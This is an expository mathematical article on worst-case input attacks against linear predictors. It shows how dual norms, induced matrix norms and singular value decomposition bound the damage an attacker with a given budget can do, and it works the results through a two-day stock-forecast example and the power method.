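# Worst-case attacks on linear predictors and the matrix norms that measure them

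## Linear predictors, input attacks and matrix norms

A linear predictor is a fixed rule that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) note in *SHERLOC* that safety-critical applications often favour linear and polynomial models because people can interpret and validate them easily. But the inputs often come from someone else, who may benefit from a wrong prediction. Suppose that a forecaster uses a publicly known linear rule, and that someone can misreport its inputs a little. What is the most damage this can do?

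The largest possible change in the prediction exactly equals the size of the permitted misreport times a norm (a measure of size) of the matrix that holds the rule's weights. Which norm applies depends on how one measures the misreport and the change.

### A two-day forecast

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, use a small example that will serve throughout. A forecaster knows a stock's price on Wednesday and Thursday and predicts

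Friday = 1.5 · Thursday − 1.0 · Wednesday.

For Saturday, the forecaster applies the rule again, using the Friday forecast in place of an observed price, so Saturday = 1.5 · Friday − 1.0 · Thursday. Substituting the equation for Friday gives Saturday = 1.25 · Thursday − 1.5 · Wednesday. Both forecasts are weighted sums of the two observed prices. If x = (Wednesday, Thursday) and M is the matrix of weights, with rows (−1, 1.5) and (−1.5, 1.25), then the whole procedure is f(x) = Mx. Statisticians call a rule that predicts a series from its own recent past autoregressive, and M is the rule's forecast matrix.

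If Wednesday's value is 2 and Thursday's is 4, the forecasts are 4 for Friday and 2 for Saturday. Now let someone report Thursday as 5. The forecasts become 5.5 and 3.25, so they have moved by 1.5 and 1.25, which are the entries in the second column of M. They would have moved by the same amounts from any other starting prices. In general, if an attacker adds an attack vector α to the input, the change in the prediction is

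M(x + α) − Mx = Mα,

and x has dropped out. A constant term in the rule would drop out too. This cancellation makes the linear case tractable: one can work out the worst attack from the weights alone, before any data arrive.

### Who attacks, when, and to what end

An attacker can interfere with a predictor while the forecaster is estimating its weights or after the weights are final. During estimation, the attacker can corrupt the data, which distorts the weights themselves. For example, a spammer can slip junk messages labelled as good mail into the collection from which a filter learns. Once the weights are final, the attacker can only alter the predictor's input, as when a spammer rewords a message until a finished filter lets it through. Mα describes this second kind of attack, in which M is fixed.

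Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort attacks partly by the stage of the life cycle at which they happen. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems. "Evasion" usually means altering the inputs of a finished model, and "poisoning" corrupting its training data. The title of Alfeld, Zhu and Barford's *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (2016) can therefore mislead, because they study a fixed model throughout.

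Choi and colleagues specify an attacker by its knowledge of the model, the changes it can make to the data, and its goal.

Attacks are usually analyzed on the assumption that the attacker knows the prediction rule. In the 2017 paper, the forecaster publishes the rule and the attacker studies it before acting. Keeping the rule secret would help little, because an observer can soon work out a linear rule from a run of forecasts, as Alfeld and colleagues observed in 2016. Suppose an observer knows only that the rule uses the past two days and that Thursday's value was 4, and then sees forecasts of 4, 2 and −1 for Friday, Saturday and Sunday. If θ₁ is the weight on the previous day and θ₂ is the weight on the day before that, the last two forecasts give 2 = 4θ₁ + 4θ₂ and −1 = 2θ₁ + 4θ₂. Subtracting yields θ₁ = 1.5, and then θ₂ = −1.

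The 2016 paper also assumes that the attacker sees every past value before choosing any misreport, and notes that an attacker who must falsify each day's figure before seeing the next is weaker. This is true if the attacker wants a particular forecast. An attacker who only wants to move the forecast as far as possible is no weaker, because Mα does not contain x and all of α can be chosen in advance.

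Attacks can be attractive or repulsive, depending on the attacker's aim. An attractive attack pulls the prediction towards a target the attacker chooses. For example, an insurance applicant might misstate her age or credit history to bring the insurer's estimate of her future costs down to a figure that earns her a low premium. A repulsive attack has no target and pushes the prediction as far as possible from what it would have been. In *Theoretical Bounds on the Adversarial Robustness of Reduced-Rank Regression*, Choi and Alfeld imagine an analyst who predicts three companies' profits from the sales of various items, and an attacker with some power over the prices of raw materials who wants those predictions to be as wrong as possible. They describe this error in words as distance from the true value, but their formula measures distance from the clean prediction Mx. The two distances differ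 whenever the clean prediction is inaccurate, and the one in the formula is the one that leads to a norm.

Real attackers usually want a particular prediction, but the repulsive attack is worth studying because it bounds the damage any of them can do. Suppose the clean forecast for Friday is 4 and the attacker's misreports can shift it by at most 2.5 either way. An attacker who wants a forecast of 5 shifts it by 1. One who wants 6.5 shifts it by the full 2.5, as does one who wants 10 and has to settle for the nearest reachable value. Alfeld and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any predictor, linear or not. An attractive attack must respect the same limits as the repulsive one, so it cannot do more damage. It does exactly as much if its target is the prediction that the repulsive attack produces and the attacker faces no penalty for misreporting. A forecaster who knows the attacker's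 limits but not the attacker's target can therefore plan against the repulsive attack alone. This plan is pessimistic when the target is modest, because the attacker will then do less damage than the bound allows.

### Three ways to measure a misreport

The attacker has a budget c, the largest size that α may have. There are several reasonable ways of measuring the size of a vector. A norm, written ‖α‖, is any measure that is zero only for the zero vector, scales with the vector (twice the misreport, twice the size), and never makes a sum larger than its parts put together. Three of them correspond to familiar limits:

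- The 1-norm, ‖α‖₁ = |α₁| + … + |α_d|, caps the total misreport over all d inputs.
- The 2-norm, ‖α‖₂ = √(α₁² + … + α_d²), is ordinary length. It caps what engineers would call the energy of the misreport.
- The ∞-norm, ‖α‖∞ = the largest |αᵢ|, caps the misreport on each input separately.

For α = (3, −4) the three values are 7, 5 and 4.

Alfeld and colleagues give a practical example of each kind of limit. A trader with a store of natural gas can use it to inflate the figures that go into a rival's forecast, on one day or over several, until the store runs out, so the limit is on the total. A hacker with a network of hijacked computers can fake only so many visits to a website per day, however many were faked the day before, so the limit applies to each input separately. The owner of a paper mill can raise the mill's electricity use by switching on heaters or lower it by cutting production,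 at a cost that grows roughly with the square of the change. In the paper, the owner weighs this cost against the gain. A fixed cap on the cost would be a 2-norm budget.

With two inputs, the permitted attacks fill a region of the plane. For c = 1, this region is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) under the 1-norm, a circle of radius 1 under the 2-norm, and a square with corners at (±1, ±1) under the ∞-norm. The diamond fits inside the circle, and the circle fits inside the square. These shapes are called unit balls, and any other budget c scales them by a factor of c.

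All three are symmetric, meaning that if α is within the budget, so is −α. The hacker's and the trader's limits are not symmetric, because the hacker can only add visits and the trader can only inflate. A norm budget therefore includes attacks that they cannot make.

### One output: the dual norm

A predictor with a single output has a vector of weights w. For the Friday forecast alone, w = (−1, 1.5), and an attack α changes the prediction by w·α = −α₁ + 1.5α₂. The largest value of w·α over all α with ‖α‖ ≤ 1 is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\* in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022). Scaling α by c scales w·α by c, so the worst attack within a budget c shifts the prediction by c‖w‖\*.

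It remains to find the dual norm, and here Hölder's inequality does the work:

|w·α| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖α‖_p, whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The three budgets need only three cases of it, each with a short proof.

When the limit is on the total change ‖α‖₁, replacing each weight's absolute value with the largest one gives |w·α| ≤ |w₁||α₁| + … + |w_d||α_d| ≤ ‖w‖∞‖α‖₁. Both inequalities become equalities when the attacker puts the entire change on the input whose weight is largest in absolute value, which is Thursday in the example. The dual of the 1-norm is therefore the ∞-norm.

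If the attacker can shift each input by at most c, the same sum is at most ‖w‖₁‖α‖∞, because no misreport is larger in size than ‖α‖∞. The attacker reaches this bound by shifting every input by the full c, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The 1-norm is therefore the dual of the ∞-norm.

The dot product w·α equals ‖w‖₂‖α‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Under an energy limit, which bounds ‖α‖₂, the attacker therefore does best by pointing α in the direction of w, where the cosine is 1. This moves each input in proportion to its weight. The largest w·α is ‖w‖₂ times the bound on ‖α‖₂, so the 2-norm is its own dual.

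| Budget | Dual norm of w = (−1, 1.5) | Best attack on (Wednesday, Thursday) | Shift in Friday's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| total, ‖α‖₁ ≤ c | ‖w‖∞ = 1.5 | (0, c) | 1.5c |
| energy, ‖α‖₂ ≤ c | ‖w‖₂ = √3.25 ≈ 1.80 | about (−0.55c, 0.83c) | about 1.80c |
| per input, ‖α‖∞ ≤ c | ‖w‖₁ = 2.5 | (−c, c) | 2.5c |

If Wednesday's value is 2, Thursday's is 4 and c = 1, the forecast is 4 without an attack and rises to 5.5, 5.80 or 6.5, depending on the attack. Reversing the signs of an attack lowers the forecast by the same amount.

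The results in the table can be explained geometrically. The attacks that shift the forecast by a given amount lie on a straight line, which moves outwards as that amount increases. The best attack is the last point where the line still touches the unit ball. This is the corner on the Thursday axis for the diamond, the corner at (−1, 1) for the square, and the point in the direction of w for the circle.

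*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) gives one formula for the best attack under any p-norm budget. The attack shifts input i by c · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Setting q = 2 gives the energy attack and q = 1 gives the per-input attack. As q goes to infinity, the whole budget goes to the input with the largest weight. Maurya and colleagues show that under any norm, the best attack is c times a vector v of size 1 for which w·v = ‖w‖\*.

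At equal c, the square contains more attacks than the diamond, so the three shifts in the table do not show that a per-input budget is inherently more dangerous. The gap between the shifts widens with the number of inputs. For a rule with a hundred inputs, each of weight 1, the three dual norms are 1, 10 and 100, and misreporting every input by one unit, too little to notice in any single input, can shift the output by 100.

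The norm is also not exact for a one-sided attacker. If the misreports on both days must lie between 0 and c, as the hacker's must, the attacker cannot use (−c, c). The attacker can raise Friday's forecast by at most 1.5c, by changing only Thursday's report, or lower it by at most c, by changing only Wednesday's. The bound of 2.5c still holds, but it is not tight.

We can also infer little about an attacker from a fixed best attack. Any attacker with a limit on the total who believes that Thursday has the largest weight, and that this weight is positive, will choose (0, c), whatever else they believe about Wednesday's weight. Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear predictors. Given an observed attack and any two of the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective, one can always choose the third to make the attack optimal. In their experiments on an energy data set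 and a breast-cancer data set, the attackers they inferred reproduced the observed attacks perfectly, yet the inferred characteristics were further from the true ones than the initial guesses were.

### Several outputs: induced norms and singular values

With more than one output, the change Mα is a vector, so measuring it requires a second norm. The induced p→q norm of a matrix A is the largest value of ‖Aα‖_q over all α with ‖α‖_p ≤ 1. The budget's norm is written first. Roth and colleagues call this the (p, q)-operator norm and describe it as the greatest gain that a signal of limited size can undergo. With a single output, the induced norm reduces to the dual norm.

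For example, let A have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), so that an attack (a, b) changes the outputs by 3a and 4a + 5b. If each input can change by at most 1, the first output can change by at most 3 and the second by at most 9. If only the larger change counts, the induced norm (∞→∞) is 9. If the sizes of the changes are added, the induced norm (∞→1) is 12, because the attack (1, 1) maximizes both changes. When the signs of the weights conflict, there may be no single attack that maximizes the change in every output, and for some pairs of norms, finding the best attack is computationally hard.

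The 2→2 norm, which measures both the misreport and the change by ordinary length, is the convenient case. For the same A, the squared length of the change is

(3a)² + (4a + 5b)² = 25(a² + b²) + 40ab.

On the unit circle a² + b² = 1, this equals 25 + 40ab, where ab ranges from −½ to ½. The squared length has a maximum of 45 at a = b = 1/√2 and a minimum of 5 at a = 1/√2, b = −1/√2. The matrix therefore maps the circle of permitted attacks to an ellipse with half-axes √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. These two lengths are the singular values of A, and the input directions that produce them are its right singular vectors. Every matrix acts as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the singular value decomposition factorises it into these three steps. The largest singular value, here about 6.71, is the spectral norm, another name for the induced 2→2 norm.

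By the one-output result, the same energy budget could move the first output of A by 3 or the second by √41 ≈ 6.40 if each were attacked separately. If a single attack achieved both, the change would have length √50 ≈ 7.07. But the attacker can submit only one set of inputs, and the best attack on the first output leaves b unchanged, while the best attack on the second changes b more than a. The spectral norm is therefore smaller than √50, and it gives the length of the largest combined change that one attack can produce. After a change of coordinates, the same calculation covers outputs that differ in importance and inputs that differ in how hard they are to falsify.

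## Reducing the worst-case attack to a spectral norm

A forecaster may know roughly what an attacker can do, such as how many website visits a hacker can fake, but not what the attacker wants. Alfeld and colleagues (2017) derive a formula for the worst attack in this case and the damage it does. They first show that, for any predictor, one hypothetical attacker can stand in for all possible attackers. They then use linear algebra to find that attacker's best attack. This step requires a linear predictor, a squared loss and an energy-type budget.

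### An attacker with unknown aims

Alfeld and colleagues describe an attacker by a target t, a loss ℓ that measures how far the prediction lands from t, an effort cost e(α), and the set P of attacks that the attacker is able to carry out. The attacker knows the rule f, sees the input x, and picks the α in P that minimizes

ℓ(f(x + α) − t) + e(α).

The loss is zero if the prediction equals the target and positive otherwise, and the effort cost is never negative. For the paper mill's owner, t might be a low forecast of electricity use, e(α) the cost of running heaters or cutting production, and P the changes in electricity use that the mill can physically make.

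The forecaster knows P but not t, ℓ or e. The forecaster also has a measure of damage, D, which applies to the change in the prediction and is zero only if there is no change. The most damage that any attacker limited to P could do is the answer to this problem:

maximize D(f(x + α\*) − f(x)) over all x, t, ℓ and e,

where α\* minimizes ℓ(f(x + α) − t) + e(α) over P.

This is a two-level problem, because one optimization sits inside another. It looks hopeless as it stands. The outer maximum runs over every possible loss function and every possible effort cost, and each combination requires solving the attacker's own problem afresh. (In the paper, the forecaster can also shrink P beforehand, for instance by verifying one of the inputs, and looks for the restriction with the smallest worst case. Each restriction leads to the same problem with a smaller P.)

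This interaction is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it and responds. The forecaster moves first by publishing the rule, and never learns how much damage the attack did because that would require knowing x. The game is not zero-sum, since an attacker who wants a forecast of 5 gains nothing by overshooting to 6, although 6 might hurt the forecaster more.

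### One attacker in place of all

Theorem 1 of the paper says that the two-level problem has the same answer as a much simpler one:

maximize D(f(x + α) − f(x)) over all x and all α in P.

The attacker's goal no longer matters, so we need to consider only the repulsive attack. To prove the theorem, fix x, let A be the most damage that any attacker with a target can do, and let R be the damage done by the best repulsive attack.

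Whatever the attacker's target, loss and effort cost, the chosen attack lies in P. R is the largest damage over all of P, so A ≤ R. We get R from A by dropping the constraint that α must be optimal for some attacker, which can never lower the maximum.

To show that R ≤ A, we need only one attacker who does damage R. Let α_rep be the best repulsive attack, and imagine an attacker whose target is f(x + α_rep), whose loss ℓ is the forecaster's own measure D, and whose objective includes no penalty for effort. Choosing α_rep hits the target exactly and brings the objective to zero, its minimum. Another attack can also reach zero only if it leads to the same prediction, and so does the same damage. So A is at least R, and the two are equal. Alfeld and colleagues call this attacker a phantom.

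The proof assumes that a best repulsive attack exists. Such an attack exists if the prediction varies continuously with the input and P is closed and bounded, as all the norm budgets considered here are.

The paper assumes that the attacker fully knows the forecaster's model, but the proof that A ≤ R uses only the fact that the attack lies in P. The bound therefore also covers attackers who misunderstand the rule or choose at random, and clerks who mistype a figure, as long as the error is within the budget. Full knowledge matters only for reaching the bound. Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, distinguish an attacker who knows the forecasting model from one who must first estimate it. An attacker who estimates M badly will generally choose an α that is not quite the worst, and so achieve less than R.

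The forecaster needs the assumption about the budget. The theorem gives no protection against attacks that the forecaster left out of P. Under the squared loss used below, the worst case grows with the square of the budget, so a forecaster who underestimates the budget by a factor of two underestimates the damage by a factor of four.

A real attacker may also do less than R because misreporting is costly. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the Friday forecast from 4 to 10, has an energy budget of 1, and minimizes the squared distance to the target plus an effort cost of 10‖α‖₂². In the best direction, an attack of length a shifts the forecast by about 1.80a, so the attacker minimizes

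(6 − 1.80a)² + 10a².

The minimum is at a ≈ 0.82. The attacker uses only part of the budget and raises the forecast by 1.47 instead of the possible 1.80. A forecaster who knew the effort penalty could plan for 1.47, but otherwise has to plan for 1.80 because the attacker might have a smaller penalty.

### Removing the input

The simplified problem still includes a maximum over x, and some predictors have no worst-case x. For example, if a predictor squares a single input x, raising x by 0.1 changes the prediction by 0.2x + 0.01, which is 0.21 when x = 1 and 2.01 when x = 10. The change grows without limit as x increases.

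With a linear predictor the change is Mα for every x, so the maximum over x does nothing and we can delete it. The problem becomes

maximize D(Mα) over all α in P.

The forecaster needs only the model's parameters to find the worst-case attack, as Choi and Alfeld point out. The neural networks that Roth and colleagues study are linear only within separate regions of the input space, each with its own matrix. Roth and colleagues therefore have to compute a new spectral norm at each data point, and that norm describes the network exactly only for attacks that stay within the point's region.

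Theorem 1 can be computationally hard to apply. With a quadratic loss, an attractive attacker minimizes a bowl-shaped function, which standard methods do quickly. The repulsive attacker maximizes such a function over P, and if P is a box, the maximum may be at any of a huge number of corners. Alfeld and colleagues note that maximizing a quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. They avoid this problem by choosing a budget whose region has no corners.

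### Unequal errors and unequal costs

Let u = Mα be the change in the predictions. Alfeld and colleagues measure the damage by uᵀWu, where the matrix W holds the loss weights. If W is the identity matrix I, this is the sum of the squared changes. Larger diagonal entries give some outputs more weight, and off-diagonal entries give weight to combinations of errors. Choi and Alfeld give the example of an economic model that uses profit forecasts for two food-service companies. If both forecasts are too high, the model will indicate that the whole industry is growing, whereas errors in opposite directions do not have this effect. A positive off-diagonal entry in W penalizes errors in the same direction.

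The budget has the same form, αᵀCα ≤ c², so the allowed attacks α fill an ellipsoid, a stretched and possibly tilted ball. A large diagonal entry in C means the corresponding input is hard to falsify. Off-diagonal entries arise when the attacker cannot change the inputs one at a time. In Choi and Alfeld's example, the attacker controls raw material prices while the forecaster looks at sales of finished goods. A rise in the price of cloth might reduce sales of aprons and shirts but increase sales of laundry detergent.

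Both matrices are positive definite, meaning that uᵀWu and αᵀCα are positive for all vectors except zero. Every positive-definite matrix has a kind of square root, so we can write W = VᵀV and C = GᵀG, with V and G invertible. Then

uᵀWu = uᵀVᵀVu = ‖Vu‖₂² and αᵀCα = ‖Gα‖₂².

This turns both the loss and the budget into ordinary lengths. The worst-case problem is now to maximize ‖VMα‖₂² subject to ‖Gα‖₂ ≤ c.

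The matrix G⁻¹ can represent how an attacker's levers affect the inputs. Suppose the attacker controls a set of levers, such as the prices of various materials, and setting them to the values in a vector k shifts the inputs by α = Kk for some invertible matrix K. If the levers have an energy budget, ‖k‖₂ ≤ c, then ‖K⁻¹α‖₂ ≤ c, so G = K⁻¹ and G⁻¹ = K. In the product VMG⁻¹, G⁻¹ maps the lever settings to shifts in the inputs, M maps those shifts to changes in the predictions, and V maps those changes to weighted errors.

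### The change of variables

The budget would be a plain ball if we measured attacks in different units. Define α' = Gα/c, so that α = cG⁻¹α'. The condition ‖Gα‖₂ ≤ c becomes ‖α'‖₂ ≤ 1, and the damage becomes

‖VMα‖₂² = ‖VM · cG⁻¹α'‖₂² = c²‖VMG⁻¹α'‖₂².

Let Z = VMG⁻¹. We still need to find a vector α' of length at most 1 that makes Zα' as long as possible. That maximum length is, by definition, the spectral norm of Z.

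To see which vector achieves it, let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d ≥ 0 be the square roots of the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ. The positive ones are the singular values of Z. The matching eigenvectors s₁, …, s_d have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so we can write any α' as a₁s₁ + … + a_d s_d. Then

‖Zα'‖₂² = α'ᵀZᵀZα' = σ₁²a₁² + … + σ_d²a_d² ≤ σ₁²(a₁² + … + a_d²) ≤ σ₁².

Both inequalities become equalities when α' = s₁. Translating back into the original units gives Theorem 2 of Alfeld and colleagues:

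- the worst attack is α_rep = cG⁻¹s₁, where s₁ is the right singular vector of VMG⁻¹ that belongs to its largest singular value;
- the worst-case loss is c²‖VMG⁻¹‖₂².

The attack α_rep uses the whole budget, and −α_rep is equally damaging. If the two largest singular values are equal, all directions in the plane spanned by s₁ and s₂ are equally damaging.

The factors V and G are not unique, which might seem to make the answer ambiguous. For example, a rotated version of V satisfies W = VᵀV just as well. But if we write out ZᵀZs₁ = σ₁²s₁ and substitute s₁ = Gα/c, the factors recombine:

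MᵀWMα = σ₁²Cα.

The only matrices left in this equation are W and C, so any valid choice of V and G leads to the same worst attack. That attack is the solution with the largest possible σ₁².

Choi and Alfeld cite the theorem in 2025 but give the loss as ‖VMG⁻¹‖₂, without the square or c. Their version ranks models correctly for a fixed budget, since squaring preserves the order of positive numbers. But it gives the wrong value for the loss and for the ratio between two models' losses. If one model's norm is twice another's, its worst-case loss is four times as large.

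The worst-case loss is proportional to the square of the attacker's budget c, so halving the budget removes three quarters of the loss, whatever M, W and C are. This is useful to someone deciding whether to limit an attacker by legal or technical means, an application that Alfeld and colleagues suggest.

They also remark that their methods extend to a forecaster who receives several inputs. Suppose that the same rule produces n separate forecasts and the attacker has one energy budget, c², for all of them. If the attacker uses cᵢ² on input i, the damage there is at most cᵢ²σ₁², so the total damage is at most c²σ₁². Spreading the attack across inputs doesn't change this maximum, though it makes each misreport smaller. If the attacker has a separate budget of c² for each input, the maximum total damage is nc²σ₁².

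The algebra behind Theorem 2 was used to study fluid flow before it was applied to attackers. There, the problem is to find which small disturbance of a given energy grows the most by time T. *Temporal behaviour of global perturbations in compressible axisymmetric flows with free boundaries* (2008) factorizes the energy matrix as F†F (F† is the counterpart of Fᵀ for complex matrices) and obtains σ₁²(Fe^{ΛT}F⁻¹) for the largest growth and F⁻¹v₁ for the disturbance that achieves it. This is Theorem 2 with c = 1, the flow's evolution e^{ΛT} in place of M, and V and G both equal to F. *A framework for the automation of generalised stability theory* (2012) allows different measures of size for the initial and final disturbances, which corresponds to choosing C and W separately. Alfeld and colleagues add the link to an adversary. By Theorem 1, the same calculation also bounds what an attacker with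 unknown aims can do.

### The two-day forecast

For the stock-price example, let W and C be the identity matrix and c = 1. The loss is then the sum of the squared changes in the Friday and Saturday forecasts, the budget is α_W² + α_T² ≤ 1 for the misreports on Wednesday and Thursday, and VMG⁻¹ is just M. With rows (−1, 1.5) and (−1.5, 1.25), the product MᵀM has rows

(3.25, −3.375) and (−3.375, 3.8125).

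Its eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, 7.0625, and their product is the determinant, 1. They are therefore the roots of λ² − 7.0625λ + 1 = 0, which are about 6.918 and 0.145. The singular values of M are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 2.630 and 0.380.

To find the attack, we solve (3.25 − 6.918)α_W − 3.375α_T = 0, which gives α_T ≈ −1.087α_W. Scaling to length 1 gives

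α_rep ≈ (0.677, −0.736).

The attacker reports Wednesday's price as about 0.68 too high and Thursday's as about 0.74 too low. Friday's forecast falls by 1.78 and Saturday's by 1.94, so the loss is 1.78² + 1.94² ≈ 6.92. If the true prices were 2 and 4, Friday's forecast would drop from 4 to about 2.22 and Saturday's from 2 to about 0.06. The phantom attacker of Theorem 1 wants exactly these two lowered forecasts. The opposite attack, (−0.677, 0.736), raises both forecasts by the same amounts.

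Rewriting the rule shows why the worst attack has this shape:

Friday = 0.5 · Thursday + (Thursday − Wednesday),

Saturday = −0.25 · Thursday + 1.5 · (Thursday − Wednesday).

Both forecasts respond mainly to the change in price between the two days and only weakly to the level of prices. The worst attack falsifies that change, lowering the apparent rise by about 1.41. An attack along the other singular vector, about (0.736, 0.677), raises both prices. It moves Friday's forecast by 0.28 and Saturday's by −0.26, for a loss of 0.145. The worst attack causes 48 times that loss with the same budget.

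Random errors of the same size cause an expected loss between these two extremes. If all directions of α are equally likely, the expected loss is half the sum of the eigenvalues, about 3.53. A forecaster who tests the rule by adding random noise of length 1 would therefore see about half the worst-case loss on average. The gap can be much wider with more inputs, because the average loss is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the number of inputs. For a rule with a hundred inputs and a single output, the average loss is one hundredth of the worst case.

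The worst attack is also a compromise between the best attacks on each day. Under the same budget, the best attack on Friday alone points along (−0.55, 0.83), and the best attack on Saturday alone points along (−0.77, 0.64). An attacker who only wants to raise Friday's forecast will choose the Friday attack, which does 6.75 damage by the forecaster's measure, just under the maximum of 6.92. The attacker loses little by combining the two attacks because they are so similar for this rule.

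### How the budget matrix turns the attack

Now suppose that Thursday's price is twice as hard to falsify, so that the budget is α_W² + 4α_T² ≤ 1. Then C has diagonal entries 1 and 4, G has 1 and 2, and G⁻¹ has 1 and 0.5. Multiplying M by G⁻¹ halves its second column, so Z has rows (−1, 0.75) and (−1.5, 0.625), and ZᵀZ has rows

(3.25, −1.6875) and (−1.6875, 0.953).

The larger eigenvalue is about 4.14, with s₁ ≈ (0.884, −0.468). To get the attack we still have to multiply by G⁻¹, which halves the second entry:

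α_rep ≈ (0.884, −0.234).

This last step is needed because the vector s₁ is in the rescaled units, and an attacker who used it directly would exceed the budget.

The worst-case attack is now about 15 degrees from the Wednesday axis, down from about 47, and Thursday's misreport has shrunk by more than two thirds. The worst-case loss has fallen from 6.92 to 4.14. A forecaster who assumed that the attacker would keep the old direction and scale the attack down to fit the new budget would predict a loss of 2.64, which underestimates the worst case by more than a third.

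Off-diagonal entries can weaken an attack without turning it much. Suppose an auditor watches the change from one day to the next, so that distorting it uses up extra budget:

α_W² + α_T² + (α_T − α_W)² ≤ 1.

C now has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Solving MᵀMα = λCα gives a largest λ of about 2.31 and an attack of about (0.354, −0.460). The loss is a third of what it was, but the angle to the Wednesday axis has grown only from 47 to 52 degrees. The attacker still falsifies the change between the two days, even though C now penalizes this more heavily, because shifting both prices together has almost no effect.

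Changing W has less effect in this example. If a squared error on Saturday counts four times as much as one on Friday, and the budget is again the plain one, the worst attack becomes (0.736, −0.677), five degrees from the original. However large Saturday's weight becomes, the attack cannot turn past the best attack on Saturday alone, which is about eight degrees from the original.

The answer therefore depends heavily on C, which has to come from evidence about the attacker. Weather forecasters face a similar problem when they use singular vectors to choose the small disturbances from which they start a set of alternative forecasts. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018), a history of ensemble forecasting at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, recounts the objection that these vectors depend strongly on how one measures the initial disturbance. The paper's reply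 is that the statistics of the errors in the estimate of the current weather provide a natural measure. A forecaster facing an attacker has no such statistics unless past attacks have come to light. One cautious response is to compute the worst-case loss for several plausible budget matrices and plan for the largest loss.

### Large matrices and the power method

A computer can quickly find the singular value decomposition of a small matrix, but the running time of standard direct methods typically grows with the cube of the matrix's size, which makes them infeasible on ordinary hardware beyond a size of about 100,000 (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026, *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*). For large matrices, Alfeld and colleagues suggest approximating the attack with the power method, which needs only repeated multiplication.

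The iteration starts with any vector v of length 1. Each round computes Zv, multiplies the result by Zᵀ, and rescales it to length 1. This doesn't require forming ZᵀZ or even Z. The product Zv = VMG⁻¹v can be computed by solving Gy = v for y, then multiplying y by M and the result by V.

The method works because each round multiplies the component of v along sᵢ by σᵢ². After t rounds, the component along s₂ has shrunk relative to the one along s₁ by a factor of (σ₂/σ₁)^{2t}, and components with smaller singular values shrink even faster, so v approaches the direction of s₁. In the two-day forecast, (σ₂/σ₁)² is about 0.021, so the method converges very quickly. If we start with the whole budget on Wednesday, v = (1, 0), the loss is 3.25. One round gives (0.694, −0.720) and a loss of 6.914, and a second gives the worst attack and its loss correct to three decimal places.

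The method fails if v starts with no component along s₁, because multiplication cannot create one. In the two-day forecast, this happens when v starts at s₂, about (0.736, 0.677). Every round then returns the same vector and a loss of 0.145.

Epperly and colleagues point out that every fixed starting vector fails in this way for some matrix. The standard remedy is to choose the starting vector at random. In *Randomized matrix computations* (2024), Kireeva and Tropp draw each entry from a normal distribution, which makes all directions equally likely, so the component along s₁ is nonzero with probability one. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) covers the spectral norm of rectangular matrices, which arise when a rule has more inputs than outputs.

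Kireeva and Tropp also bound the number of rounds. Let n be the number of inputs. After t rounds, the expected relative error in the estimate of σ₁² is at most

√(2n) · (σ₂²/σ₁²)^t.

With a thousand inputs and σ₂² = 0.9σ₁², about 85 rounds are enough for an expected error of 1%. A million inputs would take about 35 more rounds. This bound is of little use when σ₂ is very close to σ₁, but another bound, (1 + log √(2n) + log t)/t, holds regardless of the gap between them. For a thousand inputs, it guarantees an expected error of at most 1% after about 1,200 rounds. The method may not have converged to s₁ by then, but the attack it has found does nearly as much damage.

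Each v corresponds to an attack within the budget, and ‖Zv‖₂² is the damage it does when c = 1, so the estimate approaches the worst case from below. A forecaster who stops early will therefore underestimate the worst-case damage and should leave a margin.

Kireeva and Tropp say that practitioners typically use more powerful algorithms such as the Lanczos method, which also needs only matrix-vector products. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) uses the related Arnoldi method to find the disturbances that grow fastest in learned weather models. Those models are not linear, so the resulting vectors describe only the models' behaviour near a given weather state.

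An attacker can find the worst attack without knowing this theory by using projected gradient ascent, a common way of attacking neural networks. The method repeatedly takes a step in the direction that increases the damage fastest, then projects the result back onto the budget. Roth and colleagues prove that it becomes the power method as the step size goes to infinity. For a linear rule, smaller steps find the same attack. The gradient of ½‖Zα'‖₂² is ZᵀZα', so a step of size η followed by rescaling multiplies α' by I + ηZᵀZ, which has the same eigenvectors as ZᵀZ. In the two-day forecast with η = 0.1, each round shrinks the harmless component to about 60% of its previous relative size, compared with 2% for the power method, so the attacker needs more rounds to reach the same misreports.

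## Other budgets and losses, and which norms can be computed

The singular value decomposition finds the worst attack when the attacker has an energy-type budget and the forecaster's loss is a squared length. Many attackers and forecasters do not fit this description. The hacker has a separate limit on each day's fake visits, and the natural-gas trader has a limit on the total. A forecaster who pays a fixed amount for each unit of error cares about the sum of the errors, and one who would go out of business after a single bad day cares only about the largest error.

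If the budget c limits the attack's p-norm and the forecaster measures the change in the prediction by a q-norm, the largest possible change is still c times an induced norm, ‖M‖_{p→q}, because scaling an attack scales its effect by the same factor. The value of this norm, the attack that causes the largest change and the computation needed to find the norm all depend on p and q.

### Why maximizing is harder than minimizing

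Every norm is a convex function, so the damage done by a weighted average of two attacks is at most the same weighted average of their separate damages. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010) point out in *Approximating Matrix p-norms* that a convex function is easy to minimize over a convex region but generally hard to maximize. Moving downhill leads to the minimum from any starting point, whereas moving uphill leads to a point on the region's boundary that depends on where the search started and may not be the maximum.

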